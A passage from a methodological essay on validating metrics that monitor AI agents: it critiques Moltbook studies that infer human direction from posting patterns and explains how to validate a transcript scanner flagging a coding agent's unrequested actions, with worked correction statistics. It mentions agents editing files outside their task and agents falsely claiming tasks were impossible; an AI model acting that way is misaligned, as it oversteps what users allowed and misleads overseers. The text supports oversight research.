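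The number of communities is not a new outcome either, because entropy depends on it. An agent that posts in one community has an entropy of 0, one that posts in two has at most 1 bit, and one that posts in three has at most 1.58 bits. Entropy in bits never exceeds the number of communities minus one. The low-validation group averages 1.15 communities, so its entropy can average at most 0.15 bits, but the study reports 0.241. Both figures could be right if they covered different records (for example, if only one included comments) or if some agents had no posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

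### Whether verification varies at all

Email verification and owner linkage look more promising because they come from the owner and make up half of the score, but they can separate agents only if some agents have them and others do not. According to the study's description of its data, 100% of agent profiles have owner data, and Moltbook verifies each agent's identity through an X account. If every agent has both signals, the score would rank agents only by popularity and activity, with 40% of the remaining weight on karma, 30% on the follower ratio and 30% on the comment ratio.

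Other evidence about owner linkage is mixed. *Form Without Function* describes email and X verification as part of registration and counts 106,916 different X accounts across 108,490 agent profiles, so at least 98.5% of those agents had a linked owner. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link as optional, and Li found only 18,651 owner accounts for 55,932 agents. Either owners in Li's data had three agents each on average, or many agents had no recorded owner. A profile could also contain an owner field even if the owner never completed the claim. Zerhoudi and colleagues could resolve this by reporting the share of agents in each group that had each signal.

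Verification does not necessarily indicate quality. On 25 February, Moltbook began asking agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible, which verified posts rather than owners. *Form Without Function* reports that in the following week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle itself may not have caused the increase.

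### What the number of posts explains

Some of the behavioural differences could reflect how much the agents posted. For example, an agent with one post always has zero entropy. The study does not define its one-shot ratio, but it is presumably the share of agents with a single post. The reported effect size fits this reading. If 35.1% of agents across the two groups had one post, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no variable would be √(0.351 × 0.649) = 0.477. The gap of 0.346 would then be 0.73 standard deviations, close to the reported 0.72. The dataset's figure of 39% of agents with at most one post also fits this reading.

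On this reading, removing the agents with one post gives

high validation: 0.740 / (1 − 0.178) = 0.90

low validation: 0.241 / (1 − 0.524) = 0.51

Excluding single-post agents reduces the gap in entropy from 0.50 to 0.39, so they account for about a fifth of it. But the remaining agents can still differ greatly in how much they post. If every agent chose between two communities by tossing a coin, then after two posts half the agents would have used both communities and half only one, so their average entropy would be 0.5 bits. After ten posts, the average would be 0.92 bits. A difference in the number of posts would therefore create a gap of 0.42 bits between agents with identical habits, slightly more than the 0.39 left to explain.

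The same problem affects burstiness, the measure with the largest effect size. Zerhoudi and colleagues give no formula, but the usual one is

burstiness = (standard deviation of gaps − average gap) / (standard deviation of gaps + average gap)

where a gap is the time between two posts. It is −1 for an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals, and near 0 for one that posts at random times over a long period. An agent with three posts has only two gaps, which usually show less variation than a long record would. If its posts come at random, its expected burstiness is 1 − 2 ln 2 = −0.39, using the standard deviation that divides by the number of gaps. The reported averages were −0.329 for the low-validation group and −0.024 for the high-validation group. A difference of this size could therefore arise if both groups posted at random and one had far fewer posts. About 41% of all agents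 made between two and five posts, so short records were common.

Account age may explain part of the difference in activity. Agents that joined on the first day had 12 days to collect karma and followers and to post in several communities, while those that joined near the end had only a day or two. Comparing agents with the same join date and number of posts would show how much of each gap remains.

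### What the groups have in common with human direction

The groups do differ in behaviour, and the score may have a practical use. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict upvotes and found that its AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586 when low-validation agents supplied half of the training data. This is a reason to prefer data from high-validation agents when predicting upvotes, although the test is worth repeating without karma in the score.

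None of this shows that the groups differ in human direction. In the gap formula, λΔ + γ, nobody knows whether Δ is positive, negative or zero. An owner who verifies an email address may tell the agent what to post every day, or may have set it up carefully in order to leave it alone. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for direct traces of owners and found that 26.8% of posts disclosed private information such as credentials, location or the operator's identity. They treat this as possible evidence of direction, but report it only for all agents together. Comparing the groups would have come closer to testing the claim, even though an agent can reveal its owner's name without following the owner's instructions.

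Asking the owners is more direct. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed 53. They split the owners by whether their agent's posts were more or less varied than the median. In the more varied group, 68.6% of 35 owners said they changed their agent's setup at least weekly, compared with 61.1% of 18 in the less varied group. The 95% interval for this difference runs from roughly −20 to +35 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a substantial difference, but it doesn't support treating varied writing as a sign of frequent human involvement.

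The kind of involvement seemed to matter more. Among owners who had changed something, 39.4% of those with more varied agents had adjusted the model's settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 5.9% of the others. One owner described giving his agent a "library card" and avoiding narrow tasks. His choices made its output unusually varied, but he had not told it what to post. Researchers need to decide whether such choices count as human direction before they can say which group should score higher.

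### Posting rhythm and an outage

Li starts with a clearer theory. Moltbook's instructions originally told agents to check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent will do so at irregular times. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps / average gap

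and treated values below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and values above 1 as signs of human influence. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range and 54.8% in the human-influenced range. The other 82% of agents in the dataset had posted too little to classify.

Li's main evidence for this metric comes from the security breach that took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first and that this confirms the classification. The outage is a good shock to use because no agent's posting habits caused it.

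The outage also changed the metric. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for the full fortnight of the study, apart from a 44-hour break. Its 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44 would give a coefficient of variation of 1.02, and Li's method would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart, and a break of that length raises the coefficient to 1.56. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the outage. Agents that had posted before the breach and came back soon after it have this long gap, while agents that first joined later do not. Early returners could therefore look irregular even if nobody prompted them.

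A change in the site's instructions creates a similar problem. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes, according to *Form Without Function*. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five days would have a coefficient of 1.24. That would make it look human-influenced, even though it had followed its automatic schedule exactly.

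Li's account of the outage also lacks a fixed prediction. Li explains the first six hours by saying that regular agents came back later because their owners first had to notice the outage. Elsewhere, Li reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and says these agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. These explanations contradict each other, yet Li counts both results as support. The figure of 36.9% for all agents is also puzzling, because Li puts the share of classifiable agents with irregular timing at 54.8%. The early returners still stand out against that higher figure, but by less.

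Li had expected two other signals, promotional content and the characteristics of owners' X accounts, to be related to human influence. Neither was associated with posting rhythm (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both). Li concludes that the signals capture separate aspects of human involvement. They may, but the same result would appear if posting rhythm did not measure human involvement at all. Li acknowledges that the signals cannot validate each other and that the study has no posts with known authorship.

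*Form Without Function* interprets irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of automation, because the irregularity came from rapid bursts of actions separated by pauses. Of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of the study, 99 had irregular timing. One agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The study is not directly comparable with Li's, since it included comments and Li used only posts. Still, a high coefficient can come from a person who prompts an agent at odd hours or from a script that runs in bursts.

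These doubts affect Li's best-known conclusion, that people were behind the site's viral stories. Li traced six of them, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six originators had enough posts to classify. If 15.3% of classifiable agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include none 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The stories also became less common after the outage. Li takes this as evidence that they depended on people, but fashions on a new site can fade in a few days anyway.

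### A better test

Suppose researchers want to test a model judge that reads an agent's posts and rates how far a person directed them. They define human direction as the share of an agent's posts for which the owner chose the topic or the wording. A stronger known-groups test would differ from the original study in these ways:

| Part of the test | Zerhoudi and colleagues | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|
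| Group label | A score that includes karma, followers and activity | The owner's answer to a question at registration |
| Amount of activity | Any number of posts | The first six posts of agents that registered on the same day |
| Evidence that the groups differ in human direction | None | How posting changes when the site alters the agents' schedule |
| Prediction | No stated link between group and direction | Agents with hands-on owners score higher |

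Moltbook could ask owners at registration whether they plan to choose what their agent posts or let the agent decide. Registration is a convenient time because the owner has to be there to verify the account and the agent has no history yet. Because plans can change, the researchers should ask a random sample of owners a week later how many posts they prompted. Lai and colleagues received usable answers from 53 of the 285 owners they contacted. At that rate, getting 200 usable answers would require about 1,075 invitations.

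Using six posts from every agent removes the advantage that long records have on measures such as entropy and burstiness. It also excludes agents that stop before their sixth post, and agents run by hands-on owners may stop sooner than those on automatic schedules because their owners lose interest. The researchers should therefore report how many agents in each group reached six posts, and repeat the comparison using only the first post, which excludes far fewer agents.

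For the outside shock, the researchers could use a change like the one on 5 February, when the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes. Suppose agents whose owners planned to leave them alone triple their output, from five posts a day to 15, while agents with hands-on owners increase theirs by half, from four to six. That suggests the labels reflect a real difference in how people run their agents. If both groups tripled their output, the researchers would have little reason to trust the labels, and if the judge failed to separate the groups, they should not count it against the judge's accuracy. The judge is given only the text of posts written before the change, so this check uses different evidence from the scores.

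The schedule change would not reveal every kind of direction by an owner. If an owner wrote a list of topics for an agent to work through automatically, that agent would speed up along with the others. Several other things happened on Moltbook on 5 February, including a flood of comments from four accounts that Li believes one person controlled, and these may not have affected both groups equally.

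Existing data can supply only part of what this test needs. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, 2026) provides a growing record of activity on the site, from which researchers could take posts and dates. It has no answers from owners, because nobody asked them. Researchers would have to collect these from new owners, write down their predictions and wait for the next change to the schedule.

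Meanwhile, they could register their own agents, all using the same model. They might randomly assign 100 agents to receive only a general interest and another 100 to receive the topic and main point of every post. Li recommends experiments like this, in which researchers know which agents had human prompting. If a judge could not tell the two groups apart, it would be unlikely to work on other people's agents. Even if it could, it might still fail when an owner wanted to hide their involvement, since Zerhoudi and colleagues' argument implies that such an owner can always write instructions that make a directed post look spontaneous.

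## Deciding what the metric may be used for

A metric can pass a well-designed known-groups test and still be unsuitable for what a company wants to do with it. Suppose the coding-agent company has a second metric, a scanner that reads each transcript and marks the session 1 if the agent did something the user had not asked for, such as editing files outside the task, and 0 otherwise. The company could use these marks in four ways, listed below in rough order of how much evidence they require.

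| Use | Example | What a known-groups test contributes | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking groups | Unrequested actions are more common in scheduled sessions than in supervised ones. | Direct evidence, for groups like those in the test | Control groups, and group labels from a separate record |
| Following a trend | They have become more common since March. | Evidence that the metric responds to real differences | Evidence that the metric's errors have not changed since March |
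| Stating a level | They occur in 8% of sessions. | Almost nothing | Trusted labels for a random sample of sessions |
| Flagging a case | This session contains one. | A rough idea of how well the metric sorts clear cases | The share of flags that are right and the share of real cases missed, in ordinary use |

A known-groups test is weak evidence that a metric's levels are accurate, because any error common to both groups disappears when the tester subtracts one average from the other. A scanner that overstates the rate by 4 percentage points in every group still ranks the groups correctly. Subtracting one month's rate from another's also removes the error, but only if the error stays constant over time. If the scanner overstates the rate by 4 points in March and 7 in June, the company will see a rise of 3 points even if the agent behaved the same way in both months.

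Flagging is usually the hardest use because a metric that clearly separates two groups can still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags, as the earlier calculation of false flags showed. How much this matters depends on what a flag leads to. A wrong flag that takes up two minutes of a reviewer's time is much easier to justify than one that closes a customer's account.

### Reading the pattern of results

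The company can narrow down what a metric responds to by comparing its results on real groups, negative control groups and constructed groups.

| Result | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the predicted groups but not the controls | The metric probably responds to the construct, and the suspected nuisance does not explain the gap. | Use it to rank similar groups. Collect labels before using it for anything more demanding. |
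| Separates both | The nuisance affects the scores and may explain some or all of the gap. | Compare the sizes of the two gaps. Remove the nuisance from the transcripts or revise the prompt, then test on fresh sessions. |
| Separates neither | The metric may be insensitive, the groups may not differ, or the sample may be too small. | Try constructed groups, and ask session owners whether the real groups differ. Do not use the metric in the meantime. |
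| Separates constructed groups only | The metric recognises staged behaviour. It may miss real cases, or the real groups may differ too little. | Have people label a random sample of real sessions. |

The first result requires evidence that the control gap is small, and a lack of statistical significance is not enough to show this. Suppose the predicted groups differ by 6 percentage points and the controls by 2, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8 for the control gap. The interval includes zero, so the control gap is not statistically significant, but it also includes 6, so the gap could be large enough to explain the whole result.

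### Telemetry and later events

The company can also compare the scanner's results with records the scanner does not read. A guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), recommends measuring a behaviour in more than one way. For example, if a scanner detects that agents are "struggling", its results should correlate with error rates, completion times or the number of tool calls.

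For unrequested actions, the company could check the operating system's log of changed files. Sessions that the scanner marks should include changes outside the project folder more often than unmarked sessions do. This check would support only part of the metric, because the log does not show whether the user wanted a particular change inside the folder. The telemetry in Anthropic's study of coding expertise had a similar limit.

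Later events test whether the metric is related to behaviour outside the transcript. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores related to each other much as they do in people. For instance, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores had weak or negative correlations with how the models behaved in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women. Jung and colleagues used only one such task for each construct, so other tasks might have given different results. Still, anyone who had looked only at the correlations between questionnaires would have trusted the questionnaires too much.

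The coding-agent company could predict that users will undo the agent's changes within a week more often after marked sessions than after unmarked ones. It should compare sessions with similar tasks, because difficult tasks might lead to both more marks and more undone work.

### How to validate a transcript scanner

None of this evidence shows how often the scanner is wrong, so the company needs people to label some transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise running the scanner first and then choosing sessions to label from each category of its output, including uncertain cases. If the scanner reports only the sessions where it finds something, the sample must also include sessions where it found nothing, or nobody will discover what it missed.

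Raters should ideally not know what the scanner concluded or what result the researchers expect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how well models forecast events, did much of this when it checked a model that rated forecasters' reasoning. It drew 170 events at random and hid the forecasting model's identity and the model rater's scores from the human raters. On a five-point scale, the human and model scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point. The 94% figure may overstate the agreement, because a rater that gave everything a 4 would be within one point of every score from 3 to 5.

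One careful rater may be enough for an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For subjective features, Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters. Researchers can take the majority view, hold structured rounds of discussion, or fit a statistical model that estimates each rater's biases. They should also read the cases on which raters disagree. For example, two raters might disagree about whether an agent that fixes an unrelated bug has done something unrequested. A third rater would break the tie, but the company would still need to decide whether its definition of "unrequested" covers such fixes.

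The guide's example shows how easily validation and development can mix. The researchers built a scanner to detect agents refusing cybersecurity tasks, and it scored an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They added this behaviour to the definition of refusal and tested the scanner against their validation set again.

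*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against this kind of reuse. Adjusting the prompt after even an informal look at disagreements can fit a rater to the labelled cases, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. The company therefore has to test a revised prompt on fresh labelled sessions, just as it needs fresh sessions for a known-groups test. If it changes the definition, it also has to check that any labels it keeps follow the new one.

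### Correcting an average with a small labelled sample

Suppose the scanner marks 12% of 100,000 sessions. The company draws 400 of them at random, and its raters find the following:

| | Raters found an unrequested action | Raters found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner marked the session | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Scanner did not mark it | 10 | 342 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The label minus the metric is −1 for the 26 false marks, +1 for the 10 misses and 0 for everything else. It averages −0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Prediction-powered inference uses this average to correct the metric:

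corrected average = metric average over all sessions + average of (label − metric) over labelled sessions

= 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the variance of such an estimate has two parts, one from the full set of sessions and one from the labelled sample:

standard error = √(variance of metric / number of sessions + variance of differences / number of labels)

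= √(0.106 / 100,000 + 0.09 / 400) = 0.015

The corrected estimate is therefore 8%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Without the correction, the company would have reported 12%, give or take 0.2 points, which looks much more precise but is probably wrong. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected figure comes from the 400 labels, so scanning another million sessions would barely reduce it.

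*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), Dell and Rambachan's review of AI-generated measurements in economics, explains that this correction requires no assumptions about how the model reaches its answers. A bad scanner widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. But the raters' labels must be correct, because the correction treats them as the standard.

In this example, the scanner has not actually improved the estimate. The 400 labels alone also give 8%, with a margin of 2.7 points instead of 2.9. A tuned version called PPI++ does better by giving the scanner less weight:

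tuned average = average label + w × (metric average over all sessions − metric average over labelled sessions)

Setting w to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the scanner. The best value here is about 0.43, which reduces the margin to 2.3 points. Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of labelled sessions, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between label and metric. In the example ρ² is about 0.27, so the 400 labels are as useful as about 540 would be without the metric. If ρ² were 0.6, they would be as useful as nearly 1,000. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a rater below 0.2 too poor to use.

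The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a yes-or-no rater had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, yet about 37% of uncorrected tests on its scores found a difference that did not exist.

The company can also use the labelled sample to check whether individual marks are reliable enough to act on. Only 22 of the 48 marks were correct (46%, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 60%). Correcting the average does not identify the false marks, and there are probably about 6,500 of them among the full 12,000 marked sessions.

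### Why the sample must be random

If the company had labelled only marked sessions, the average difference would have been −26/48, or −0.54. The "corrected" rate would have been 0.12 − 0.54 = −0.42, which is impossible. Less extreme selection, such as labelling only sessions whose users sent feedback, produces errors that are harder to notice.

The sample does not have to represent every kind of session equally, as long as the company knows each session's chance of selection and none has a chance of zero. It could label 200 marked and 200 unmarked sessions, as the log-analysis guide's advice on categories suggests, and weight the results by how common each kind is:

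0.12 × (−0.54) + 0.88 × 0.03 = −0.04

At the same error rates, this design gives a margin of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 from a simple random sample. Without the weights, the corrected rate would be −0.14.

### When nobody can supply the labels

This method works for unrequested actions because careful raters can usually find them in the transcript. It cannot correct an autonomy score for human review that happens outside the transcript, because the raters would not see that review either.

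Session owners can sometimes supply the missing labels, although low response rates would make the sample less random. If nobody can supply them, as with the hidden instructions behind an old Moltbook post, random sampling does not help.

As an alternative, Dell and Rambachan discuss treating several models' ratings as repeated noisy measurements. If three or more raters do better than chance and make independent errors, researchers can use the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each one is wrong. But AI models have similar training data and often make the same mistakes. Researchers can instead assume some limit on how closely the errors are related and report a range of possible error rates. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, but it may be too wide to be useful.

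### When a validation expires

A validation applies to a particular rater, product and population. Several ordinary changes can make it out of date:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | The rater makes different errors on the new model's transcripts. | Labels on a fresh random sample, and the known-groups test |
| New product default | The group labels change meaning, as they did when auto mode became the default. | The choice of groups and the prediction |
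| New mix of users or tasks | The average error changes, even if the rater does not. | Labels on a fresh random sample |
| New rater model or prompt | The company now has a different metric. | All validation of the rater, starting with the existing labelled cases |

Acting on the scores can also shrink the gap between groups, so a smaller gap after an intervention does not by itself mean that the metric is no longer valid.

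*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a model rater's judgements with old error rates can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the rater's raw judgements put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using labels from each model's own answers restored the correct order but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 15 points, because the rater was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers.

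The company may also be unsure how to apply old labels to a new setting. Suppose it extends its agent to customer service, where the scanner marks 20% of sessions, and it has no new labels. It could assume that marked and unmarked sessions contain an unrequested action as often as before (22/48 and 10/352), which gives an estimated rate of 11%. Or it could assume that the scanner still catches 22/32 of real cases and wrongly marks 26/368 of the others, which gives 21%. Dell and Rambachan call the first assumption outcome stability and the second measurement stability. Because the estimates differ so much, the company would do better to label new sessions than to pick an assumption.

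### Telling a change in the metric from a change in behaviour

When the rater changes, a company can estimate the effect on scores by having the new rater score a fixed set of old transcripts. Suppose the company's average autonomy score rises from 4.2 in June to 4.7 in July, and the company also replaced its judge model between the two months. On the same 500 old transcripts, the old judge averaged 4.3 and the new one averages 4.6, so the change of judge accounts for the 0.3-point difference. If the new judge shifts scores by the same amount on current sessions, changes in behaviour, users or tasks would account for only 0.2 points of the 0.5-point rise.

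The company can check that assumption by having both judges score July's sessions. It has to do this while the old model is still available, because providers often retire models. It should also rerun the current judge on the fixed set every month. Scores should vary only slightly between runs, and a larger shift suggests that something has changed at the provider or in the company's own software.

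If the fixed set has trusted labels, the company can also use it to estimate a new judge's errors without paying for more labels. However, the set contains no transcripts from later agent models. A judge could score all 500 transcripts exactly as before and still score a later model's writing incorrectly, so the company also needs a few fresh labels each month.

Checking a metric repeatedly raises the risk of false alarms. If each weekly check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.975⁵², or 73%. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, part of the documentation for a software package, shows this in simulations with 100 batches of 160 sessions, 40 of them labelled. Testing each batch separately eventually exceeded the permitted rate of false alarms. Methods designed for repeated checks stayed within it,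 and combining labels with the model's ratings detected real changes faster than using labels alone.

### What to report

Researchers can easily search through models and prompts until one gives the result they want, so readers need to know how they chose and tested the metric. Dell and Rambachan provide a checklist for AI-generated measurements. A published validation of a monitoring metric should cover its main points, along with the known-groups results and the metric's permitted uses:

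- **Construct:** the definition, including how it handles borderline cases.
- **Metric:** the exact model version, full prompt and settings, with the model's saved outputs where privacy allows.
- **Labelled sample:** its size and date, and how the researchers selected it. If they have no labels, they should explain why and say what other evidence supports the metric.
- **Raters:** who they were, what instructions and information they had, how often they disagreed and how the researchers resolved disagreements.
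- **Development:** which cases the researchers used to write the prompt, and confirmation that they kept these out of the validation.
- **Correction:** the method, the corrected estimate and its interval.
- **Known groups:** the predictions made in advance and the results of every comparison, including controls and failures.
- **Uses:** which uses the evidence supports and which it does not.
- **Expiry:** the agent versions, product defaults and users covered, and the changes that will require a new validation.

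The scanner's entry on uses might state that an estimated 5% to 11% of sampled sessions contained unrequested actions, and that the company may use marks to choose sessions for human review. It should also state that the company must not restrict an account because of a mark alone, since about half of the marks are wrong.
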